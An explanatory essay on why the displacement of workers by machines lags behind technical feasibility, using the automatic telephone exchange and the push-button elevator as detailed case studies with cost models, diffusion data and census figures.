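# Why automating an occupation lags decades behind the technical capability to do it

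## What counts as a delay, and from when to measure it

Jobs sometimes last for decades after the arrival of the machine that automates them. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in March 1889. The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most American telephones, closed its last manual exchange on 4 June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California. This 89-year gap is evidence that machines displace workers slowly, but how strong it is depends on what Strowger's switch could do in 1889.

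Automatic telephone equipment could not at first do the operator's job in a large city. AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s failed because the equipment brought no real savings and no better service than operators gave, according to the company records that Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examined in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. The equipment did not match operators on connection times and error rates until around 1917. AT&T then began to recommend it for large cities, and put its first dial telephones into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

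### Five dates

Five dates in a history like this one are easy to confuse. *Invention* is the date of the first working device or its patent. *Technical feasibility* is the point at which a machine does a task as well as a worker under ordinary working conditions, not just in a demonstration. The *break-even point* comes when the machine's full cost, including the cost of reorganizing work around it, falls below the labor cost it saves. *First adoption* is when a workplace first puts the machine into regular use, and *adoption* after that is the share of workplaces or output in which the machine is used. *Displacement* is a fall in the number of people employed in the occupation caused by the machine.

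The *automation lag* is the time from technical feasibility to displacement. Many published figures start the clock at invention or stop it at the very last holdout, and the choice can change the answer by a factor of forty:

| Counted from | Counted to | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Invention, 1889 | Last manual Bell exchange, 1978 | 89 |
| Technical feasibility in large cities, about 1917 | Last manual Bell exchange, 1978 | 61 |
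| Invention, 1889 | First AT&T dial telephones, 1919 | 30 |
| First AT&T dial telephones, 1919 | 60% of the Bell System on dial, 1940 | 21 |
| Technical feasibility in large cities, about 1917 | First AT&T dial telephones, 1919 | 2 |

"Ninety years" and "twenty years" both accurately describe the same events, but the twenty-year figure is better for a question about jobs. The ninety-year count ends with Catalina, which had only about 2,000 inhabitants. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate from census records that a city's change to dial cut its operator workforce by nearly half, so displacement closely followed adoption, town by town.

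The dates can also come in a different order from the one above, because feasibility always depends on what the machine would replace. By 1904 independent telephone companies were running Strowger switches, more than a decade before AT&T judged the technology good enough. Some of the early buyers were small rural exchanges that had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock, where the alternative to the machine was no night service.

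Another drawback of measuring from invention is that it includes years when nobody could have bought the technology. *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread, cites Mensch's analysis of several hundred major innovations, which found that fifteen to forty years typically passed between invention and first commercial or public use. A lag of fifty years from invention may therefore include only about ten in which employers could choose whether to adopt the technology.

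### Tasks and occupations

Technical feasibility applies to individual tasks, while displacement happens to whole occupations. A *task* is one piece of the work that makes up an occupation, such as connecting a call in the job of a telephone operator. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 18,796 tasks for 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of jobs. That is about 18.5 tasks per occupation, so a machine that does one task perfectly leaves, on average, more than 17 others.

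Some tasks are easy to separate from the rest. When the washing machine took over laundering, little else in the household had to change. An *interdependent task* is one whose method cannot change unless many of the tasks around it change too. A robot that carries plates in a restaurant, for example, has to match the pace of the kitchen and the diners, and somebody still has to take the orders and bring the bill.

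### When a machine pays

An employer gains from buying a machine if the savings over its life are worth more than the cost of putting it in:

(W − c) × A > P + R

W is the wages saved each year, c the yearly running cost, P the purchase price and R the cost of reorganization. A is the annuity factor, which turns a yearly sum into its value today. It equals (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r for an interest rate r and a life of n years.

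Suppose a machine costs 100,000, needs 10,000 a year to run and replaces one worker paid 40,000 a year. Reorganizing the workplace costs another 150,000. Over ten years at a discount rate of 8%, the annuity factor is 6.71, so the net saving of 30,000 a year is worth about 201,000 today. That is twice the price of the machine but less than the 250,000 needed for the machine and the reorganization together, so the employer keeps the worker. At a wage of 50,000, the saving is worth about 268,000 and the purchase is worthwhile. The break-even wage is a little above 47,000, so a rise in wages can justify the purchase even if the machine doesn't change.

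The same arithmetic shows why doing most of a job can be worth much less than doing all of it. Suppose the machine takes over tasks that fill 60% of the worker's hours, and the employer manages to save 60% of the 40,000 wage. The net saving drops to 14,000 a year, worth about 94,000, which is less than the price of the machine alone. But if one machine replaces two workers entirely at the same running cost, the saving is worth about 470,000 and the purchase easily pays off.

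Outsiders usually leave out R. It is part of what economists call *complementary investment*, the spending on equipment, training, software and reorganization that a machine needs to be profitable. A shop that buys barcode scanners also needs inventory software and suppliers who print the codes. The 150,000 in the example is modest by some standards. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall 2004), a survey, cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson that put the full cost of a networked computer system at about ten times the cost of the hardware.

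R also depends on the *installed base*, the existing buildings, vehicles and equipment designed for the old method. Nineteenth-century British farms had small fields divided by hedgerows, which did not suit the mechanical reaper. Similarly, using electric power well in a factory required a new layout for the whole plant, so many owners waited to adopt it until they were building a new plant.

The American history of the reaper is a fair test of how well the condition fits real decisions. Obed Hussey patented his machine in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, but farmers did not buy reapers in large numbers until the mid-1850s. According to an economic history article from the Richmond Fed, the economist Paul David argued that most farms had been too small for a reaper to pay. The minimum size then fell as farm wages in the Midwest rose relative to the price of the machine. The reasoning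 is the same as in the worked example, with acres in place of workers.

Using records of actual buyers, Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early purchasers, as well as local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services. The condition still applies, because neighbors who share a machine also share P, but it can't be worked out for each farm separately. This makes it somewhat less certain that farm size explains the twenty-year wait.

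Tractors are better evidence for the condition. They were on sale in the United States from 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell fastest before 1920, yet few farmers bought one in that decade. Farm wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s, then rose sharply until the end of the Second World War, and tractors spread rapidly while wages were rising. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, reports a model by Manuelli and Seshadri that uses the changing costs of tractors, horses and the labor each required to reproduce the whole transition.

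For AI, Li and colleagues have tried to measure the distance between feasibility and break-even directly. They estimated what it would cost to automate each of 420 tasks that computer vision could in principle do, at the accuracy the job requires. For a single firm, the tasks worth automating accounted for only about 11% of the pay for all these tasks. The share rises steeply when many firms use one system and split its development cost, much as farmers shared the cost of the reaper. Because the estimate comes from a calibrated model of one kind of AI and will change with prices, the existence of a gap between what is feasible and what is profitable is a more reliable finding than the 11% figure.

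An employer may do better to wait even after a machine passes the break-even point. Hall points out that the choice is between adopting now and adopting later, because most of the cost is *sunk*, meaning the buyer cannot get it back if the machine disappoints. In the earlier example, the employer who pays 50,000 would gain about 18,000 by buying today. If the employer expects the machine's price to drop from 100,000 to 70,000 within a year, buying then would yield about 48,000, which is worth roughly 45,000 today, so waiting is better even though the machine is already profitable. Uncertainty about how well the machine will work is another reason to wait.

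### From one employer to an industry

Employers differ in size, in the wages they pay and in the age of their buildings, so they reach break-even in different years. If most of them lie near the middle of the range and a few at either end, a steady fall in the machine's cost produces the *diffusion curve*, the S-shaped path of adoption over time: slow at first, then fast, then slow. Electric motors supplied about 4% of the horsepower in American factories in 1898 and leveled off at around 90% some four decades later. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

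share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where K is the ceiling, b the speed, and a places the curve in time. Adoption reaches half its ceiling at t = −a/b.

A second mechanism produces the same S-curve. If employers hear about the machine from one another, news spreads slowly while few have heard, quickly once many have, and slowly again when hardly anyone is left to tell. An S-curve alone therefore cannot show whether cost or information held employers back. It also shows only how many have adopted the machine, not how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that diffusion no longer follows a logistic curve once the data include intensity of use.

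The long flat start of an S-curve makes delays in adoption hard to measure. The diesel locomotive dates from 1912 and first ran on an American railroad in 1925. Twenty years later, diesels still made up only about 10% of locomotives, and an observer could have called the technology a disappointment. By 1955, they made up almost 90% and had nearly replaced steam.

Whether even full adoption displaces workers depends on *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose labor is the only cost, and a machine cuts both the labor per unit and the price by 10%. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy about 20% more, and the total work grows by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 5% more, and the work shrinks by 5.5%. In an occupation like the first, the automation lag may never end, or may last at least until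 demand stops growing.

### Which cases get counted

The telephone switch is famous because its adoption was slow. A machine that eliminated an occupation in five years surprises nobody afterwards and seldom gets a monograph, so a list of well-known cases will lean toward long delays. Feigenbaum and Gross note that hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics all spread quickly, without greatly changing how farmers or doctors worked. A sample chosen without regard to how surprising each case was would be a better guide to typical delays.

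The closest equivalent for workplaces is a 1961 study in which the economist Edwin Mansfield followed twelve major innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railroads, nearly all of which required heavy new equipment. Stokey reports that the time until half the firms had adopted an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8, far less than ninety years. But Mansfield covered only the larger firms, which tend to adopt first, and all twelve innovations eventually spread to every one of those firms. His figures also exclude any years between feasibility and the first purchase.

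Studies of whole countries give much longer figures. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated that countries had adopted fifteen technologies an average of 45 years after invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) working paper, extended the analysis to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 41 years, ranging from 2 years for 4G mobile networks to 117 for mechanical spindles. Both averages run from invention to a technology's arrival in a country and don't count workers, so they leave out the decades that can pass between a country's first tractor and a fall in its number of farmhands.

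The starting dates are also somewhat arbitrary. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, which gives an average lag of 37 years. Electric cars were on American streets around 1900, and counting from then would make the lag more than a century. Fink and colleagues also find that newer technologies have shorter lags, which is probably right, but the size of the drop is partly an artifact of their data, which end in 2023 and so could not include a forty-year lag for a technology from 2009.

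Selection also biases the average delay in the opposite direction. According to *Time for a Change*, the overwhelming majority of inventions never come into use. Every sample above consists of technologies that eventually succeeded, and a machine that could do a job but never displaced anyone has no end date to include in an average. A forecaster looking at a new machine doesn't yet know whether it will succeed, so an average over the successes will be too short by an unknown amount.

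## Telephone operators and the automatic exchange

Telephone switching was unusually slow to automate, but its records are good enough to show what caused the delay. AT&T's engineers recorded why they first rejected automatic switches and why they later recommended them. Local newspapers announced the date each town would start dialing, and the census counted each town's operators before and after. AT&T also lacked the usual reasons for delay. As Feigenbaum and Gross point out, it had capital, made its own equipment, and had studied automatic switches for years.

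### The operator and the machine

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange, where operators connected calls by plugging wires into jacks. Most local calls in a large exchange took two operators. An "A" operator answered the caller and passed the call to a "B" operator, who rang the other party. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Colleagues looked up numbers, sorted out failed calls or set up long-distance connections. In 1920 operators made up 65% of the telephone industry's workers, and the great majority were young women.

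Strowger's system let callers connect their own calls. In its developed form, each turn of a dial sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete a circuit to the other telephone. AT&T's first dial exchanges handled only local calls this way, and customers still needed an operator for long distance, information and emergencies.

The automatic exchange failed AT&T's pilot tests in the early 1900s partly because human operators were so good. According to an internal AT&T history from 1937, operators at the time of the tests were already giving fast, accurate and dependable service in exchanges of almost every size. Even so, in 1904 AT&T's engineers inspected Strowger switches that independent companies were running in cities such as Fall River, Dayton and Grand Rapids, and from 1907 they ran laboratory tests, field studies and cost comparisons almost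 continuously.

When AT&T's engineering department finally recommended automatic equipment for large cities in 1917, it expected to need 70 to 80% fewer operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a companion paper about the workers, reports that the department advised keeping operators in smaller cities with a single exchange.

Most of the 28 years between Strowger's invention and the recommendation therefore don't count as automation lag, because the machine was not yet as good as an operator where AT&T most needed help. After 1917 AT&T moved quickly for a large company. 32% of Bell telephones were on dial by 1930 and 60% by 1940, so half must have been on dial by the mid-1930s, a little under twenty years after automation became feasible. AT&T spent the next four decades converting the shrinking remainder of the network, ending with Catalina Island in 1978.

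The quality of a switch is hard to judge apart from the system around it. Some of the work before 1917 went into the machine itself, and some went into making the machine and the telephone business fit each other. The second kind of work is closer to what people usually mean by a delay in adoption.

### What else had to change

Connecting calls was an extremely interdependent task. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, prices and billing assuming that an operator would answer every call.

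Numbering is the best example because it looks trivial in hindsight. In a city with several exchanges, a caller asked for the exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. A dial with only ten digits could not send a name. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the digits, so that a caller could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name and then the number. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without this.

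Other changes were more expensive. Every subscriber needed a new telephone with a dial, a new number and a new directory. The local company had to rewire the exchange and sometimes put up a new building for it. Since a city's exchanges did not all convert at once, engineers developed semi-mechanical switchboards to pass calls between the manual exchanges and the automatic ones. With no A operator on the line, the company needed new ways to monitor calls and help callers who misdialed. It also needed mechanics to maintain the equipment.

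Customers had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations, and some customers resented having to do the operator's work. Automation also shifted the companies' spending on switching from mainly wages to mainly equipment. This changed their costs and returns, but they could not adjust their prices to match until a regulator approved.

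Preparing a single exchange took two to three years. The change itself, called the *cutover*, took a few minutes. Technicians usually did it at midnight on a Saturday, cutting the wires to the manual switchboard and connecting them to the machine.

The connection between switching and everything outside the switchroom was a harder problem for automation than the operator's other duties. Operators also timed calls and wrote tickets, which a machine that only connects people would leave undone. Feigenbaum and Gross reject the idea that these duties were the obstacle, because telephone companies had little trouble giving them to other workers once dial service began. This matters for other occupations, since a list of the tasks in a job would reveal the duties a machine leaves undone but not how the job connects to everything outside it.

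### Why a cheaper machine can raise costs

Feigenbaum and Gross put the argument into a small model. A firm carries out several activities, say billing, directories and call monitoring. Each activity has a task of its own and also depends on one shared task, which here is switching. The firm can do each task by hand or by machine. If γ₀ is 1 when switching is automatic and 0 when it is manual, and γᵢ is the same for the activity's own task, the unit cost of activity *i* is

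g = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) − β if both tasks use the same method

g = 1 − ½α(γ₀ + γᵢ) if they use different methods

The parameter α is the saving from using machines for both tasks, so each machine contributes half of it. The parameter β is the benefit of having the two tasks match. Take α = 0.3 and β = 0.2:

| Method | Calculation | Unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything manual | 1 − 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Automatic switching, the rest manual | 1 − 0.15 | 0.85 |
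| Everything automatic | 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.50 |

The switch does its own task more cheaply than an operator, yet installing it alone raises the firm's unit cost from 0.80 to 0.85, because the firm gains 0.15 from the machine and loses 0.20 from the mismatch. These costs leave out the price of the machines, so the firm would be worse off even if the switch were free. Automating switching alone pays only if ½α is greater than β, which requires a better machine or a smaller penalty for mixing methods.

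Automating everything brings the cost down to 0.50, but then the firm has to pay for a machine in every task. Suppose there are ten activities and each machine costs 3,000 a year. The firm needs eleven machines, one for each activity and one for switching, which cost 33,000 a year. It saves 0.30 on each activity, or 3 per customer per year, so it needs at least 11,000 customers to break even. (This leaves out Feigenbaum and Gross's extra term, which makes costs grow with the number of activities.) A firm with 5,000 customers would rationally keep its operators, even though full automation would cut its unit costs by more than a third.

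The model explains why a sensible employer might keep rejecting a machine that does a task better than the worker. It also predicts that many activities will change at once, which fits the cutovers, but it does not explain how many years the change took. Feigenbaum and Gross did not estimate α or β from AT&T's accounts, and the values above are only illustrative. AT&T could also automate in part. It ran manual and automatic exchanges side by side for decades and kept operators for long-distance calls throughout the period of the study. Semi-mechanical switchboards and letters on the dial made this mixed system more workable, which in the model means a smaller penalty for a mismatch. With β at 0.1 instead of 0.2, automatic switching on its own would lower the unit cost from 0.90 to 0.85.

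### Why small towns waited

Once AT&T had a method that worked, it could repeat that method from town to town, so interdependence explains the slow start better than it explains the sixty years that followed. Feigenbaum and Gross point to the size of the local market to explain those years.

A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000, and a city with 45,000 has about a billion, roughly 2,000 times as many connections for 45 times as many customers. In a big city, operators had to reach more positions on the switchboard, learn more exchange names and pass calls through more hands. Adding subscribers made the service slower and more expensive for everyone. AT&T was also running short of the young women it was willing to hire. It warned in an internal memo of 1930 that at the current rate of growth it would soon need most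 of those living in American cities.

If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, so does the saving from automation. An exchange with Q subscribers has about Q²/2 possible connections. If automation saves s per possible connection and the automatic exchange costs F, converting saves money when sQ²/2 is greater than F. The smallest exchange worth converting therefore has about √(2F/s) subscribers. Lowering that threshold from 10,000 subscribers to 1,000 would require F to fall to a hundredth of its old value or s to rise a hundredfold. Small exchanges needed less equipment than large ones, so their disadvantage was smaller than this formula implies. Still, the square root helps explain why automatic exchanges reached small towns so late, even though the machines were steadily improving.

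The order in which cities converted fits this well. Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of cutovers and combined them with AT&T's own list for large cities. The average size of the cities falls steadily from one period to the next:

| First cutover in the city | Number of cities | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 117,000 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 44,000 |
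| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,000 |
| None by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample were at least partly on dial, compared with 79% of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Many Americans lived in small places, with 43.5% of the population rural in 1940 and more than a quarter still rural in 1980.

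Other factors explain less of the delay. The Depression and the wartime shortage of copper both interrupted the work, but neither lasted long enough to explain a delay of decades. Conversions did not come earlier in cities where a larger share of young women already had jobs, as would be expected if a general labor shortage had driven them. Cities whose operators had formed a union by 1920 were somewhat more likely to convert by 1940, but a city's population has nearly ten times the explanatory power of any other factor.

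Population still leaves much of the timing unexplained. Managers of AT&T's regional companies decided when to convert, and similar towns could switch to dial many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a mill town of similar size ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939.

There are two further doubts about the market-size argument. The city data end in 1940, so the account of the last 38 years is a plausible extrapolation. The national figures also do not clearly show costs rising with the square of the network's size, as the argument assumes. The number of telephones nearly doubled between 1907 and 1917, while the industry went from 12.7 employees per million calls to 12.0. Better manual switchboards and the spread of the telephone into small towns may have hidden rising costs in the big cities. But it is probably safer to say that large exchanges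 gained much more from automation than small ones did, without specifying an exact formula.

### Did monopoly cause the delay?

AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this time, so it may have had little reason to automate quickly. If that explains the delay, the case has few lessons for competitive industries.

American regulation probably encouraged automation. Regulators set telephone rates to limit AT&T's return on its capital. Under such a rule, a company that replaces wages with equipment has more capital on which to earn the permitted return, and can cite the expense when it asks for higher rates. Newspapers of the time reported rate increases alongside many cutovers to dial service, with the cost of the new system as the stated reason.

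The experience of Britain and Australia also suggests that the American rules were not the cause. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, 64 years later. The same change took 79 years in Australia, from 1912 to 1991, and 59 years in the Bell System, from Norfolk to Catalina. All three figures run to the last manual exchange, so they all overstate the typical delay in the same way.

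However, state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both Britain and Australia. The comparison therefore rules out American rate regulation and private ownership as explanations for the delay, but it provides very little evidence about competition. The independent American companies provide more. Thousands of them entered the business after the original Bell patents expired in 1894, and many competed directly with Bell. Only a handful bought Strowger switches over 25 years, though they did so long before AT&T. Competition evidently wasn't enough to make the early machine attractive.

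Competition might even have slowed automation by splitting a city's subscribers between several networks, each too small to justify the equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 2021 study by Macher, Miller and Osborne, who found that cement plants facing more competitors were less likely to upgrade to fuel-efficient kilns. Cement kilns are only an analogy, though, and nobody can observe how fast a competitive telephone industry would have automated in the 1920s. The size and even the direction of monopoly's effect on the delay remain uncertain.

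### How many operators lost their jobs

Feigenbaum and Gross measured displacement with a *difference-in-differences* design. They took the change in the number of operators in cities that converted to automatic exchanges and subtracted the change over the same years in cities that had not. They used the second group to estimate what would have happened without conversion. They adjusted for city size and for trends in each state, and restricted the sample to 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually converted in one night. Of these, 261 converted before the 1940 census.

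The reported fall of nearly half rests on a coefficient of −0.443 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to about 36%. Either way, the loss was large, though well short of the 70 to 80% that AT&T's engineers had predicted for big cities. Young women bore most of it. In the companion paper, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 falls immediately by 50 to 80%. Complicated calls still needed a person, and companies gave those to older, more experienced operators. Telephone companies also took on about 10% more female clerks and 14% more electrical engineers after a cutover.

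In the national figures, the same displacement is almost invisible for a decade:

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,000 | 135,000 | 182,000 | 153,000 |
| Operators in other industries | 2,000 | 6,000 | 23,000 | 41,000 |

Telephone companies employed more operators in 1930 than at any other census in the period, although nearly a third of Bell telephones were on dial by then. The network was growing so fast that manual exchanges hired more women than the automatic ones shed. The automation lag, measured from technical feasibility in 1917, was therefore at least thirteen years for the occupation as a whole, but close to zero for an operator in a town that had just converted. Even in 1940, the total number of operators, including those at private switchboards in offices, hotels and hospitals, was only about 5% below its 1930 level.

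The total number of operators fell only slightly, but who did the work changed much more. Operating had been one of the most common first jobs for American women, yet the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators for telephone companies fell from about 108,000 in 1930 to about 42,000 in 1940. Over the same decade, the number of all other operators in the industry rose from about 74,000 to 110,000.

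### What became of the operators

Individual operators are difficult to follow over time because most women changed their surname when they married. To solve this, Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their own ancestors. They traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, both in cities that converted and in cities that did not. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighborhoods.

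Ten years later, operators in cities that had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators than those in other cities. Conversion had cut the share who stayed in the job by about a third. Very few moved to other work in the telephone industry. Women who were already over 25, some of whom had made a career of the job, were hurt most, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Operators of any age who still had a job were in occupations that typically paid about 5% less than those they would have held without the cutover.

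These effects are real but smaller than the loss of so many jobs would suggest, mainly because few operators stayed long. Turnover ran as high as 40% a year, and at that rate an exchange could lose a third of its staff within a year without dismissing anyone. Companies also had two or three years' notice of each cutover and hired temporary operators for the last months. Some women did lose their jobs. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a report published in 1933. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, many at lower pay and after a period of unemployment.

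After a cutover to an automatic exchange, young women entering the workforce could no longer count on operator work. Cutovers removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women in a town. Because so many women held the job only briefly, a much larger share of each generation lost a possible first employer. Yet Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of young women at work. They estimated a change of 0.03 percentage points in that share, while the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points.

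The estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points, so its 95% confidence interval includes a fall as large as the entire loss of operator jobs. Growth in other jobs provides stronger support. Among young women who were working, the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points after a cutover and the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 points, which together nearly offset the 1.5-point fall in the share working as operators.

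Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) report in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, that working women aged 19 to 22 ended up in jobs with similar pay, but those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to be in lower-paid ones. The wage data are too limited to show whether pay within each occupation also fell, since they cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

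Most of the new typing and secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have gone to work for the telephone company. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities, where most of the jobs went to men. In the cities that the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment fell after the operators' jobs disappeared.

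## Elevator operators and the push-button elevator

The usual story is that inventors had built a driverless elevator by 1900, but passengers were too frightened to ride in it, and operators kept their jobs until a 1945 strike turned building owners against them. Henn (2015) told this story on American public radio in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, as a lesson for the makers of self-driving cars, and put the delay at more than fifty years.

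Push-button elevators went on sale around 1900, but like Strowger's early switches, they could do the operator's job only where that job was easy.

### The elevator of 1898

When engineers began patenting push-button controls in 1886, elevators ordinarily had an operator who brought the car level with each floor by hand and opened and closed the doors. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray in the trade magazine *Elevator World*, begins with a design by John H. Clark of Boston. The rider had to hold a button down until the car reached the right floor. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for each floor and needed only one push. However, a switch under the car's floor disabled the call buttons on the landings while anyone was inside, so the elevator could serve only one person or group at a time.

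The manufacturer Otis began selling an automatic elevator for private houses in 1898. According to its brochure, "a child can operate the car with entire safety." The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, examined one in 1902 and recommended its inventors for a medal. As Elevator World recounts, the Institute's committee thought an attended elevator was fairly simple to design, because the attendant could use judgment when something unusual happened. In an elevator for unskilled riders, the designers had to plan for every combination of calls and mistakes.

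Automatic elevators were technically feasible in houses and small apartment buildings by about 1898. Tall office buildings were much harder to automate because automatic elevators of the time answered one call at a time, stopped level with the floor only at fairly low speeds, and relied on riders to work the doors.

The limit of one call at a time alone would have ruled out the automatic elevator. Suppose an automatic elevator takes two minutes for a round trip and carries one rider each time, so it moves 30 people an hour. An attended elevator that carries 12 people and takes four minutes, because it makes more stops, moves 180. The owner would need six automatic elevators, each with its own shaft, to replace one attended elevator.

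### From one car to a bank of cars

Engineers solved the leveling problem in the early 1920s with a mechanism that brought even a fast car exactly to the floor. In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for patents on what became known as *collective control*. An elevator with this system stored all calls and stopped for them in floor order, picking up everyone going its way. Otis advertised it in 1926 as an advance comparable to the dial telephone.

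Otis sold collective control in two versions, one for elevators with an operator and one for elevators without. The version without an operator was installed mainly in apartment houses, and riders still opened and closed the doors themselves. Busy buildings had power-operated doors and an operator to close them. Gray suggests that the power doors of the time may have been too crude to run safely without an operator. According to Elevator World, the same engineers designed a third system for department stores, in which the operator started the car and announced the merchandise on each floor.

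Large buildings also had to coordinate many cars. In New York's Woolworth Building, a dispatcher followed the cars on a board of lamps, according to *Woolworth Building Elevators*. By 1926 Otis could link two automatic cars so that the second started only when calls built up, but this system was for apartment houses. A 1930s patent, *Elevator control system*, still described an attendant on every car as an essential part of existing systems for heavier traffic. Its inventor had reason to make older systems look bad, but Otis was still selling attended cars for busy buildings, which supports the description.

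Automatic control of a group of cars arrived around 1950. Time's *Goods & Services* reported on an Otis installation in an insurance company's offices in Evanston, Illinois. Otis said the system made self-service practical in busy office buildings for the first time. The controller favored up trips in the morning and down trips at quitting time. Otis's automatic elevators also gained electronic doors that reopened when they sensed a passenger in the way, as the company advertised in *The Hong Kong & Far East Builder*.

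As late as May 1950, Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at Otis, wrote in a patent application that operatorless elevators were "not practical" in office buildings with heavy traffic. He proposed moving the operators to a control desk, where they would watch the cars on closed-circuit television, ask passengers for their floors and press the buttons remotely. Shirley had an invention to promote, but Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* shows that other engineers were still working on crowding at the doors and on full cars that kept stopping for more passengers. 1950 is therefore about the earliest reasonable date for technical feasibility in busy offices.

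### How many operators there were

The historical tables in the Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* and its companion series on detailed occupations include elevator operators:

| Year | Elevator operators in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
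| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The number of elevator operators grew more than sevenfold while push-button elevators were on sale, then fell by about a fifth in the 1950s and by half in the 1960s. Changes in the census categories make small differences unreliable (the 1950 figure is 94,000 under the 1960 definitions), but the effect of these changes is far too small to explain the decline.

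Growth in the number of operators slowed well before the peak, from 66% in the 1920s to 28% in the 1930s and about 11% in the 1940s. Collective control may have begun to replace operators in apartment houses by then. The Depression and the war also held back construction, and the national totals don't show how much of the slowdown came from each cause.

### Why operators stayed

**Cheap labor.** Operators' wages were low, but they were a large expense for a small building. J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building owners and managers in 1927 that round-the-clock service on two elevators took four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total. Using the earlier break-even calculation, ten years of those wages at a discount rate of 8% have a present value of about $27,000, so an owner could pay up to that much extra for automatic elevators. In a busy office building, the same wages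 paid for far more rides.

Automatic elevators started in small buildings, where an operator spent much of the day waiting, whereas automatic telephone switching paid best in big cities and reached small towns last. Some building owners compromised with *dual control*, employing an operator for the rush hours and switching the car to push buttons for the rest of the day.

Once group control existed, its price was not much of an obstacle in new buildings. *Time* put the cost of the Evanston system at 2½% more than that of ordinary attended cars. On a hypothetical $200,000 installation, that would be an extra $5,000, a little more than a year's pay for Morgan's four operators at 1927 wages.

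The best evidence that passengers' distrust delayed automation comes from the 1950s. *The New Yorker* reported in 1954 that owners were putting automatic elevators into new buildings but running them with operators until tenants were "brave enough" to press the buttons. This was a true delay, since the owners had already bought the machines and were still paying operators. Manufacturers tried to shorten the delay with recorded voices. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes a 1954 Westinghouse system that asked riders to press a button and told them to stay calm if the car stopped unexpectedly. Otis introduced its own version a year later.

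Fear is a much weaker explanation for the delay in the decades before 1950. Families had been riding push-button elevators at home since the turn of the century, and tenants of apartment houses had been riding them since the 1920s. IEEE REACH's *The Electric Elevator* (2019) describes early anxiety about electricity and about hanging twenty stories above the ground, but both dangers were the same with an operator in the car. Henn's account of people walking into a driverless elevator and straight out again is believable, but it doesn't indicate how many people did so or how long this continued. Distrust probably delayed automation in some office buildings by a few years after 1950.

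**Building codes.** There is no good evidence that laws requiring attendants delayed the switch to automatic elevators across the country, though individual cities may have required attendants in some buildings. No general ban on automatic elevators can have existed, because owners of houses and apartment buildings installed them throughout the period. The first national safety code dates only from 1921, according to a timeline in the Las Vegas Review-Journal.

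New York's main building workers' union, Local 32B, began with a strike by elevator operators in 1934, so it cannot explain the delay during the thirty-six years before that. Its later contracts may have protected some jobs, but higher wages and repeated strikes also gave owners a reason to automate. The union outlasted the occupation. In 1976 it had 42,801 members, according to the Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008), more than the number of elevator operators in the whole country in 1970.

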